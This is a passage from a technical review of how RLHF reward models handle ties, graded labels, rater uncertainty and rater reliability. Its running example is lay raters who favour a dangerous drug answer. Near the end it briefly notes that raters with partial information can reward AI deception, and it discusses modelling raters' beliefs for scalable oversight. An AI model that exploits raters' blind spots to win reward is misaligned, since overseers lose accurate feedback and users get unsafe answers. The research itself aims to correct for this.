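Raters in this model guess mostly when the answers are close in quality, so large gaps shrink only slightly. For example, a true gap of 5 becomes 4.5. But if 80% of raters guess no matter how far apart the answers are, as in the earlier example, the learned gap can't exceed 0.41. The formula therefore describes the error from forcing raters to choose between similar answers, but understates the error from asking them about subjects they don't know.

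Liu and colleagues used the formula to correct training on HH-RLHF, which has no tie labels. Pythia-160M, a very small model, reached 60.4% test accuracy with a θ of 5, up from 53.3% with ordinary DPO. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of its decided comparisons against ordinary DPO with Llama 3 as the judge, and 53.7% with Qwen 2.

The other main experiment had no human tie labels, so the same two language models labeled which of the dataset's about 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama marked 847 pairs and Qwen marked 3,553. Training with a tie-aware loss worked better as the share of these pairs in the training data grew. But the counts are low for a θ of 5, at which equally good answers would tie two-thirds of the time. Either the language models labeled too few ties, or the correction helped for some other reason.

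Chen and colleagues built both tie models into DPO and tested them on translation and summarisation. For each sentence, a language model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then for each prompt treated the pair with the smallest reward gap as tied.

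Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO perform worse. The tie-aware versions, trained on the same mixture, performed about as well as ordinary DPO without ties and kept the policy closer to its starting point. They were also better at recognising ties. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, the Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 73% as tied or clear. Ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs classified 60% correctly and recognised a third of the ties. It often gave one of two nearly identical translations a much higher reward.

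Using ties produced translations and summaries of similar quality to discarding them, while changing the policy less. The ties came from automatic scores, so the answers in a tied pair were similar by those scores. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when answers labeled as tied are very different in quality.

### Do ties mean that the answers are close?

Both formulas make ties less likely as the gap grows, but votes from Chatbot Arena don't follow this pattern closely. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to these votes in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. When they used the same tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the errors for ties were more than 10%. When they let the parameter vary between pairs, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. So how often two chatbots tie must depend on more than the difference in their strength.

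Whether raters call a draw seems to depend partly on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Arena datasets in which 30% to 40% of votes were draws. Draws were almost as common between chatbots with very different ratings as between evenly matched ones. But they were 37% more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 rated very easy, and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. Rating systems predicted later votes, including draws, 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms when they ignored draws in updating the chatbots' ratings. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

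A draw can still be an accurate verdict on two particular answers, because a strong chatbot and a weak one can both answer an easy question correctly. But the results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that the chatbots are equally good. Tang and colleagues also did not find significantly more draws on the hardest questions, where voters are presumably least able to judge. Some of those voters may have picked a winner anyway.

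### Soft and graded labels

Soft labels work with the ordinary loss. If three of four raters prefer A, the label is 0.75 and the best-fitting reward gap is 1.1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking this gap. A gap of 1.1 could mean that a quarter of people strongly prefer B, or that everyone finds A slightly better.

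Most preference pairs have only one label, so Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model to estimate how people's votes would split. They had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness, and turned the votes into a margin like the one in Llama 2's loss. The margin ranged from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. They then compared the trained reward model's predictions with three people's estimates of how ten people would vote.

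The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several acceptable answers but barely changed on prompts with a single correct answer, going from 0.802 to 0.799. This is discouraging for factual questions. However, only 44 of the 150 test pairs had a single correct answer, and the test measured expected popularity instead of correctness. All ten votes also come from one language model and reflect its misconceptions, so a false claim it consistently votes for would get the largest margin.

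Graded labels record how strongly each rater prefers an answer. Developers have usually converted the grades into numbers by hand. One scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues describe turns four grades, from the strongest preference to the weakest, into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to reward gaps between the two answers of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Another scheme multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. Nothing ensures that these numbers match what raters mean by the grades.

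The researchers' alternative, ordinal regression, learns the boundaries between grades together with the rewards. Each grade covers a band of perceived gaps, and its probability is

P(grade) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(upper − d))) − 1 / (1 + e^(−(lower − d)))

where "upper" and "lower" are the limits of the band. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, a pair with a true gap of 1 gets that grade 24% of the time. With only one boundary on each side of zero, the formula is the same as the Rao-Kupper model.

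A Llama model trained this way predicted the exact grade for 29.7% of 448 test pairs and came within one grade for 72.5%. For reward models that used hand-set numbers and had boundaries fitted after training, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. The advantage was less consistent when the task was only to pick the better answer. On RewardBench, the version with symmetrical boundaries had the highest average in three of six combinations of model and dataset, and methods with hand-set numbers had the highest in the other three.

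It also made fewer and smaller mistakes than a standard Bradley-Terry model. It misjudged 282 RewardBench pairs instead of 433, and its average reward gap on misjudged pairs was 0.5 instead of 3.8. But the method penalises large boundary values, which may shrink all rewards, including correct ones, so the smaller gap may overstate the improvement.

Raters choose the middle grade on the scale both when they find two answers about equal and when they are unsure which is better. In either case, training pushes the difference between the answers' reward scores towards zero.

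### Rewards with a mean and a spread

A single score can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half love and half dislike. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the causes of split votes, therefore trained a model to predict both the average reward people would give each answer and how much their rewards would vary.

If both rewards vary from person to person, so does the gap between them. The researchers counted a gap under 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. The model's predicted distribution of gaps therefore gives a predicted share of raters for each label. Training adjusts the averages and spreads of the rewards to bring these shares close to the real ones. The researchers also assumed that a person's rewards for the two answers are more closely related when many raters called a tie, since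 people tend to judge similar answers alike.

AUROC measures how well this model identifies pairs that strongly divided the raters. It is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, while a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 when a small reward gap was used as the sign of disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, compared with 0.482 for Bradley-Terry.

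Part of the gain comes from the standard model doing slightly worse than chance. The new model still ranked the two pairs in the wrong order about 38% of the time on MultiPref. Both models predicted which answer raters preferred with about 66% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 version of the model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how much disagreement it predicted. The disagreement was often about policy or interpretation. Of the 50 highest-ranked prompts, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were ambiguous. Such a model could help a developer find matters of taste, but it would predict little disagreement about the wrong drug answer if nearly all the lay raters liked that answer.

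There is also a mathematical obstacle to learning spreads. If rewards follow a normal distribution, with mean m and spread s (the standard deviation), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ[(m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Suppose A has a mean of 2, B has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1. The formula predicts that 92% of people prefer A. It makes exactly the same prediction if the means are 20 and 0 and the spreads are 10. Multiplying every mean and spread by the same number never changes a prediction, so no amount of win-or-lose data can determine how large a spread is. The fixed bands for slight and significant preferences help with this, because they set a scale for the gap.

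Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels for single answers, one recording whether the answer clears a low bar and the other whether it clears a high bar. The shares of judgments that put an answer above each bar are enough to determine its mean and spread. For example, suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of judgments put an answer above the low bar and 16% put it above the high bar, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

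With these anchors, models trained on MultiPref reached up to 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels and 73.2% for the mean-and-spread model without anchors. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, a version with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% for Bradley-Terry.

All the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. The methods without anchors didn't receive these labels, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information in them about which answers are good. The spread may also partly reflect how hard it is to predict another model's scores, rather than how much people disagree.

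A developer can use the spread to choose answers more cautiously. Fang and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and its choices improved when they used a pessimistic score, which lowers the reward of answers with a large spread. This helps avoid answers that people disagree about or that are hard for the model to score.

### Why "can't tell" doesn't fit

In the first section's example, nine of ten pharmacists chose A. Adding ten "can't tell" answers from lay raters as half-wins cut the gap from 2.20 to 0.85. Entering those answers as ties in the newer models does similar damage.

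| Model | Pharmacists only | With ten "can't tell" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 3.19 | 1.03 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 4.39 | 1.69 |

The tie models start from larger gaps because, with these parameters, ten judgments without a tie suggest that the answers are far apart. The gaps then shrink by more than half because the formulas treat each tie as a report that the answers look similar. But whether a lay rater can judge the pair depends on its subject and what the rater knows, and may have little to do with the size of the gap.

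The Rao-Kupper model seems able to represent an unsure judgment, because θ already describes how large a difference a rater needs to notice it. A developer could give lay raters a very high θ on drug questions. If θ were about 148, a tie from a lay rater would pull a reward gap of 2.2 towards zero with a force of only 0.06, compared with 0.71 when θ is 3.

But the high threshold also makes a guess far more damaging. Under the model, a rater with such a high threshold would choose B only after seeing an enormous difference in its favour. If a lay rater guesses B instead of admitting ignorance, the label pulls the gap towards B with nearly the maximum force of 1. The model can represent a rater who notices only large differences, but not one who sees no difference and guesses anyway.

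### A separate outcome for "unable to judge"

A more suitable model would treat a label as the result of two steps. The rater either can or can't judge the pair, and only a rater who can judge it compares the answers. If u is the chance that the rater can't judge the pair, then

P(can't tell) = u

P(A over B) = (1 − u) / (1 + e^(−d))

P(B over A) = (1 − u) / (1 + e^d)

The value of u should depend on the question and the rater. A simple choice is

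u = 1 / (1 + e^(−(difficulty − expertise)))

Education researchers use a formula of this kind, the Rasch model, to predict whether a student will answer a test question correctly. If the drug question has a difficulty of 2, a lay rater with an expertise of 0 has an 88% chance of being unable to judge it. For a pharmacist with an expertise of 5, the chance is 5%. Each rater would need a separate expertise value for each subject, because the same pharmacist may know nothing about tax law. The model can also include ties if the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula replaces the Bradley-Terry formula in the second step.

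The loss for a "can't tell" label is −ln u, which doesn't contain the reward gap. The label therefore doesn't change the gap, which would stay at 2.20 in the example above.

Discarding the ten answers would have the same effect. If the two steps share no parameters, the separate outcome doesn't improve the reward compared with discarding. The developer does gain an estimate of u for every question, including new ones. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 2.2, but u is 0.05 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The first is a well-understood comparison, while the second relies on the few people who felt able to judge it. The developer could send the second pair to an expert or let the policy move less on similar questions, without recording that the answers are close.

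The model can also make use of forced choices. Let g be the chance that a rater who can't judge the pair guesses A. The share of forced votes for A is then

(1 − u) / (1 + e^(−d)) + u · g

In the earlier example of shared error, 70% of raters didn't know about the interaction and only a quarter of them picked A, so A received 46% of the votes. With u = 0.7 and g = 0.25, the formula gives 95% as the share of informed raters who chose A, and the gap is 2.9 instead of −0.16. But if the developer wrongly assumes that uninformed raters guess at random and sets g to 0.5, the formula gives a share of only 37%, so the correction makes the error worse.

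Forced votes alone don't show what share of raters are unsure (u) or how often unsure raters guess a given answer (g). A rating form could measure both by including a "can't tell" option and asking raters who choose it which answer they would pick if they had to. The developer would leave these guesses out of the reward model's training data and use them to measure which way uninformed raters lean, for example towards confident wording.

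The model has two main weaknesses. First, it assumes that the gap doesn't affect whether people can judge a pair, but a lay rater may well be able to reject an absurd answer about drugs and still struggle with a subtle error. If u depends on the gap, a "can't tell" label affects the reward again, and the developer has to work out how much of that effect is justified. Second, the model relies on raters to recognise their own ignorance, which many people in the earlier experiments failed to do.

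### Models of indecision about values

Researchers who study moral choices have fitted models with a separate outcome for indecision. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, which had 15 such questions, 60 people had to choose a patient, while 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

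| Treatment of coin flips | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin flips allowed | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Allowed, then dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Allowed, then split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Dropping the 275 coin flips and splitting them evenly both gave results that differed from the forced votes by a statistically significant amount. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the undecided answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, so many people who preferred to flip a coin apparently still leaned toward one patient.

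The researchers then compared several models, each with a different explanation for indecision. Each model gives a score to patient A, patient B and indecision, and a higher score makes that response more likely. In one model, people are undecided when the patients seem almost equally deserving. In others, they are undecided when both patients have a strong claim, when neither does, or when each patient is better in some respect.

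In a second study, they fitted these models to individuals, who each compared 40 pairs. Of the 106 people who used the coin at least once, 29 were best described by the model based on small differences, the assumption behind the usual tie formulas. The model in which both patients have a strong claim fitted 22 best, and a general-purpose neural network fitted 30. Each fit used only 20 answers, so an individual result isn't very reliable. Together, though, the results suggest that people can be undecided for different reasons even when answering the same kind of question.

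McElfresh and colleagues mention that a voter may be undecided because they feel unqualified to choose. None of their models represents this, because each calculates indecision from how the person values the two patients. The participants also had all the information the task required, so the study couldn't measure a lack of knowledge.

A more recent model distinguishes conflict from indifference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) assumes that a person has several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting family. These priorities conflict if the person must choose whether a runaway trolley hits 1,000 strangers or their mother. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, the person is indifferent because none of their priorities favors either option. In simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer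 questions to work out someone's priorities when the person could report being undecided, even if the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

The learner benefits because, in this model, indecision is evidence that the person's competing priorities are roughly in balance or that none of them applies. Flanigan and Si suggest that their results also matter for training language models, which may well be true for requests that involve a conflict of values. On the drug question, though, the same learner would treat a lay rater's "can't tell" as evidence about how the rater weighs the two answers, even though the rater doesn't know which one is true.

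## Can training learn which raters to trust on which questions?

Raters who feel sure of a wrong answer won't choose a "can't tell" option. A developer could instead use the labels to estimate how reliable each rater is, and give less weight to raters who are often wrong. But without an answer key, the only evidence about which answers are right comes from the same raters.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

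In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the true labels and the raters' reliability together. Their method needs several raters to label the same items. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater chooses each label when each possible label is the true one. The procedure, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out for use with language models, alternates between two calculations:

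1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to fill in the confusion matrices.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each label is to be true, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With two possible labels, a vote from a rater who is right with probability a shifts the log-odds of the label they chose by ln(a / (1 − a)). The shift is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one vote from the better rater outweighs five from raters who are right 60% of the time.

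*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's method with simpler ones in a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre raters. With three labels per item, majority vote and a vote weighted by reliability each recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. Its lead was larger when raters' errors depended on the true label (88.1% against 79.4% for both voting methods), because a confusion matrix, unlike a single reliability weight, can record such a pattern. In preference data, though, the labels just mean "first answer" and "second answer", so a confusion matrix can record a habit of choosing the first answer but not a habit of choosing the more confident one.

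The method assumes each item has one true label. When *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to safety ratings, the method treated legitimate minority views as incompetence.

It also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), this essentially requires errors to come from slips or inattention rather than from biases related to the content. A shared preference for confident wording breaks this assumption.

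### Mixing a preference with a coin flip

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, apply the same idea to preference pairs. They give each rater a reliability q between 0 and 1, and write the chance of choosing A as

P(A over B) = q / (1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − q) / 2

where d is the reward gap. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise the rater flips a coin. This is the earlier formula for random guessing, but with a separate guessing rate for each rater.

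Suppose three raters with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 vote A, B and B, and that an informed rater would always choose the better answer. The first rater is right 95% of the time, because half of that rater's guesses are right by luck. The other two are right 55% of the time. If neither answer was more likely to be better before the vote, the odds in favour of A are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.45 / 0.55) × (0.45 / 0.55) = 12.7

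So A has a 93% chance of being better, even though the majority chose B. It would take 15 votes from raters with a reliability of 0.1 to outweigh the first rater's vote.

A developer doesn't know the reliabilities in advance. Aczel and colleagues estimate them by calculating the chance that each label reflects a judgment rather than a coin flip:

γ = q · P / (q · P + (1 − q) / 2)

where P is the current Bradley-Terry probability of the answer that the rater chose. The rater's new reliability is roughly the average of γ over all their labels, and each label affects the rewards in proportion to its γ. Take a rater with a reliability of 0.5. If the current rewards give the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, γ is 0.64. If they give it a 10% chance, γ is 0.17. A rater's score therefore rises when their choices match the current rewards and falls when they don't.

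Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a different formula, in which reliability multiplies the reward gap:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here β is the rater's reliability, not the strength of the penalty on the policy. It ranges from 1 for an ideal rater to −1 for one who tends to pick the worse answer, with 0 for random guessing.

The two formulas describe different kinds of weak rater. With a q of 0.1, a rater picks the better answer at most 55% of the time, however bad the other one is. With a β of 0.1, a rater picks the better answer 55% of the time when the gap is 2.2 and 73% of the time when the gap is 10. The second formula better describes a lay rater who can reject an absurd answer about drugs but misses a subtle error.

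### When reliability depends on the subject

One score per rater isn't enough when knowledge varies by subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, give this difficulty its name.

They tested its effect with four simulated raters, each most reliable in a different region of a task. A program had to balance a pole on a cart in one task and make a simulated figure walk in the other.

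| How the program chose a rater | Reward for balancing | Reward for walking |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert rater for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

Walking clearly improved, but the balancing scores varied so much across the five runs that the difference is less certain. Some comparisons also paired clips from different regions, and no rater could judge those well. Pairing more similar clips raised the walking score slightly, to 950, but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips provides little information. An answer that combines medical and tax advice might cause the same problem, since neither a pharmacist nor an accountant could judge all of it.

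These results show what a developer could gain by knowing each rater's expertise, but not whether training can learn it. The researchers supplied the expertise values themselves, and they report that early attempts to solve the problem suggest it is hard. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) later found in a simulation that an algorithm earned more reward when it chose which rater to ask than when it got one at random.

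*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's reliability by subject while fine-tuning a language model on labels from several raters. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random choice among the options. The labels are classes or multiple-choice answers, not preferences.

In one experiment, three simulated raters labelled two sets of science questions and a set of riddles. Each rater was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% of the time on the other two. The largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with REALM, 54.9% with ordinary training, and 64.8% when trained on correct labels. REALM was given the set each question came from. A developer with ordinary chatbot prompts would have to sort them by subject first, and "medicine" might still be too broad if a surgeon and a pharmacist judge the same drug question differently.

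### How much does it help?

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM with real labels from four public datasets. On the three where raters differed widely in quality, REALM did best in all 12 combinations of dataset, model size and number of labels per item, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. On the fourth, where trained raters were about equally good, it made almost no difference.

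The researchers kept only the raters who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which made the differences between raters unusually large. A company that already screens its raters would probably gain less. In simulations with five question-answering datasets, REALM beat ordinary training by 5.0 points on average and did better in 152 of 162 configurations.

The method measured reliability less accurately when there were only two options, as in a preference pair, because a good label is then hard to tell from a lucky guess. In one simulation with two options, a rater who was right 90% of the time received a reliability of 0.28. The method still ranked the raters in the right order, and the model was nearly as accurate as it was with correct labels.

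Shejole and colleagues tested their formula on two sets of real comparisons with correct answers. In one, 4,091 people had made about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. In the other, which was much smaller, people had judged which of two passages was harder to read. For faces, the formula did only very slightly better than the standard Bradley-Terry model, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed easy test questions. When the researchers added simulated raters who guessed, always chose the same side or deliberately chose the wrong answer, the Bradley-Terry model got much worse while theirs held up well. None of these simulated raters had a plausible misconception, such as judging age by hair colour.

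The method learns a separate score for each face or passage, so it can't score a new answer, which a reward model has to do. The paper leaves extending it to RLHF for future work.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, come closest to ordinary preference training. They apply Dawid and Skene's method to the votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the labels A, B and tie. They then drop pairs whose most likely label is a tie and train with DPO or a similar method, giving more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree.

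| Study | Task | Measure | Without reliability | With reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasvand and colleagues | Spotting personal attacks, one label per comment | Accuracy | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Shejole and colleagues | Which face is older | Accuracy | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Shejole and colleagues | Which passage is harder | Accuracy | 68.0% | 69.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Training Llama-3-8B with DPO on MultiPref | Wins against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 35.6% | 38.3% |

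The win rate in the last row is based on a language model's judgments, so it can't show whether the answers became more accurate. Part of the gain may also come from discarding contested pairs rather than from identifying good raters. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% for simple aggregation. But when Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence, the win rate rose only to 36.1%, which suggests that the reliability estimates contributed to the gain.

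The weights can't protect against a mistake the raters share. With the scaling coefficient at 1, a pair that splits the reliable raters evenly gets a weight of 0.5, and one they all agree on gets 0.88. If every lay rater picked the dangerous drug answer, that pair would get the highest weight.

### When most raters share a mistake

All these methods treat agreement as evidence of reliability. Suppose three pharmacists and seven lay raters judge many pairs like the drug example. The pharmacists are right 95% of the time and the lay raters 25% of the time, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties, picks the wrong answer for 64% of the pairs.

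| Raters | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority vote | Final estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| Lay raters | 25% | 68% | 75% |

Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority vote, so it first gives the lay raters higher accuracy estimates. Each repetition reinforces this difference, until the procedure counts a pharmacist's vote for A as strong evidence for B.

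The false estimates fit the votes exactly as well as the true ones, because reversing every correct answer and every rater's accuracy leaves the predicted votes unchanged. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that choosing between them therefore requires outside information, such as the developer's knowledge that one rater is better than chance.

Assuming that no rater is worse than chance doesn't reliably determine that direction. The best fit then treats as reliable whichever group's agreement explains more of the votes. Here that is the pharmacists, because they nearly always agree with one another. A procedure that starts from the majority vote can still get stuck on the wrong solution, though. If the lay raters chose the wrong answer 90% of the time instead of 75%, even the best fit would treat them as the reliable group.

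Scoring each rater across all subjects can help identify which raters are better than chance, because most people are right about cooking. But lay raters who do well on cooking then get as much weight on drug questions as the pharmacists. Scoring raters separately by subject avoids this, but then training can't use the cooking questions to work out whose drug ratings are better than chance.

Including the difficulty of each question doesn't help either. GLAD, an extension of Dawid and Skene's method that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, gives the chance of a correct label as

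P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

The formula can represent a question that is hard for everyone, but not one that lay raters usually get wrong and experts usually get right. A hard question has an ease near zero, so everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. Lay raters with positive ability do worse than chance only if the ease is negative, and the formula then predicts that pharmacists, who have more ability, do even worse.

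Ghiasvand and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they had three simulated raters label every question. One was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%.

| Training labels | Science questions, four options | Physical common sense, two options | Medical research, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, ordinary training | 44.9% | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| Majority vote | 43.0% | 39.3% | 28.5% |
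| Dawid and Skene's method | 19.4% | 35.1% | 18.6% |
| REALM | 56.6% | 64.8% | 60.8% |

Dawid and Skene's method did worse than random guessing on all three sets, because the two bad raters pulled its estimates towards the wrong answers. REALM probably avoided this because its language model started with some relevant knowledge, so its early predictions matched the good rater more often. REALM's accuracy also depended on how quickly its reliability estimates adjusted. In a version of the two-option test with one label per question, accuracy was 66% when they adjusted quickly but 41% when they adjusted slowly, because the model had already learned the bad labels by the time the estimates changed.

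A model that already knows some pharmacology might identify the pharmacists in the same way, but one that shares the lay raters' misconception would give the pharmacists low scores.

### Finding the right direction

A few trusted labels can show which group is right. Suppose pharmacists check 20 drug pairs and find that a lay rater judged five correctly and 15 wrongly. This result is about 59,000 times as likely for a rater who is right 25% of the time as for one who is right 75% of the time. As with CleanRM's clean labels, the checked pairs must resemble the unchecked ones.

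Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use trusted labels to look for bad labels instead of bad raters. They estimate how much each training pair raises or lowers the reward model's error on a small trusted set. To test this, they flipped some labels in HH-RLHF to favour longer or more sycophantic answers. The method was better at finding the flipped labels than several alternatives, including asking GPT-4o. It needed only 171 trusted pairs for sycophancy. In the original dataset, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled.

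To test for each bias, the researchers built a trusted set that opposed it, such as a set of short, good answers to reveal a preference for length.

Another approach is to model the bias that raters share. FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues review, replaces random guesses with guesses that depend on known irrelevant features, such as which item appears on the left. A developer could add length or confident wording as a feature. But if the wrong answer is always the more confident one, the developer can't tell from the labels whether raters are responding to confidence or to correctness.

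*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking labels from people and AI judges. It jointly estimates the chance that a label is correct and the chance that the judges share a bias, and updates both estimates as new judgments arrive. It therefore doesn't automatically treat agreement as proof of accuracy, but a developer still needs outside evidence to determine whether the judges agree because they are right or because they share a bias.

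A developer could also score raters by how consistently they answer repeated or reworded questions, rather than by how often they agree with each other, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes. This would avoid penalizing a pharmacist for disagreeing with the majority, but it wouldn't catch lay raters who are consistently wrong.

### Missing identities and single labels

Many preference datasets lack the information these methods need. Dawid and Skene's method requires several labels per item, but Anthropic's 2022 dataset and Llama 3's preference data have only one label per pair. REALM can work with one label per item because its model connects similar questions, but it still needs a record of which rater gave each label.

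Public datasets often don't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues found very few datasets with several labels per item, and one of the two they used, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters. They treated each label's position in the file as a separate rater, so everyone listed first shared one score. They found consistent differences between positions, and training on the resulting labels improved most of their results. But if different people fill the same position, its score combines their labels and can't show which of them know about drugs.

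Even a dataset that identifies its raters may have too few labels from each rater on each subject. MultiPref's 227 raters labelled an average of about 184 pairs each. If 2% of the pairs concerned medicine, the average rater would have judged about four of them. Someone who guesses has a 31% chance of getting at least three out of four right. Huang and colleagues found that most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few pairs, so those scores are weak evidence of their ability. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems with raters who disagree, has the same weakness when labels are sparse.

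A company that collects its own data could avoid these problems by storing an anonymous code for each rater, recording the subject of each prompt, and having several people judge some of the same pairs. It could also send each rater enough questions on one subject to make the rater's score on that subject meaningful.

### Modelling what a rater believes

A developer can use a reliability score to decide how much weight to give a label, but the score doesn't explain why the rater chose it. Lang and colleagues earlier proved that raters with partial information can reward deception when their beliefs differ from the truth. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling those beliefs directly. If a lay rater prefers answer B because they believe it is safe, their choice is evidence that they value safety, even if B is dangerous.

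One approach describes each answer by its features, such as clarity or a dangerous claim, and assumes that each feature is worth a fixed number of points under a person's values. An answer's true value is the total for the features it has, while the rater's rating is the total for the features they believe it has. A developer who knows both the true and the believed features can infer the points from the ratings, then calculate the true value of every answer.

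Suppose a lay rater gives 2 points to answer B, which is clearly written but dangerous, and the rater notices only the clarity. We can infer from the rating that clarity is worth 2 points, but we can't infer anything about danger. A reward that adds 10 points for dangerous advice therefore fits the rating as well as one that subtracts 10. Now suppose the rater also judges answer C, which is equally clear but tells the user to swallow the whole bottle.

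| Answer | True features | Believed features | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Clear, dangerous | Clear | 2 | −8 |
| C | Clear, dangerous | Clear, dangerous | −8 | −8 |

The rating of C shows that danger subtracts 10 points, so B is really worth −8 as well. Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code. An evaluator misses a security flaw in one program, so the ratings can't rule out a reward that favours such flaws. Adding a program in which the evaluator notices the flaw resolves the ambiguity.

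Ratings provably determine the true reward if the true features of every possible answer can be written as sums of multiples of the features that the rater believed the rated answers had. When this condition fails, prior knowledge of a person's values can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. But if a feature never enters the rater's beliefs and nothing else is known about its value, more ratings of the same kind won't help.

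With this approach, even a unanimous, mistaken vote for B can help reveal what raters value. But the developer has to know what the raters believed about each answer and which features the answer really has, and both are hard to find out. Someone must still discover that the drugs interact. The theory also assumes that raters can state an answer's value as a number, although an appendix covers choices between options in a special case.

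Nobody can list every feature that matters to a person, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the exact model can. A broader model is more likely to include the truth, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it may take more varied ratings to determine the reward.

They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, because researchers have found that many such representations translate into concepts people understand. They report no experiments with real raters. For the drug question, the AI model's representations would have to capture both the interaction and the lay rater's belief that there isn't one. If they captured only the belief, the corrected reward would still favour answer B.

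## Does modelling uncertainty improve rewards on facts that are hard to check?

Modelling what raters know should help most on factual questions, where a poor judgment can miss a right answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, tests this idea most directly. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a rater's feedback should match the rater's true values. When raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the adjusted preference models put more value on qualities such as factuality than existing methods did. The abstract gives no formula, dataset or figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

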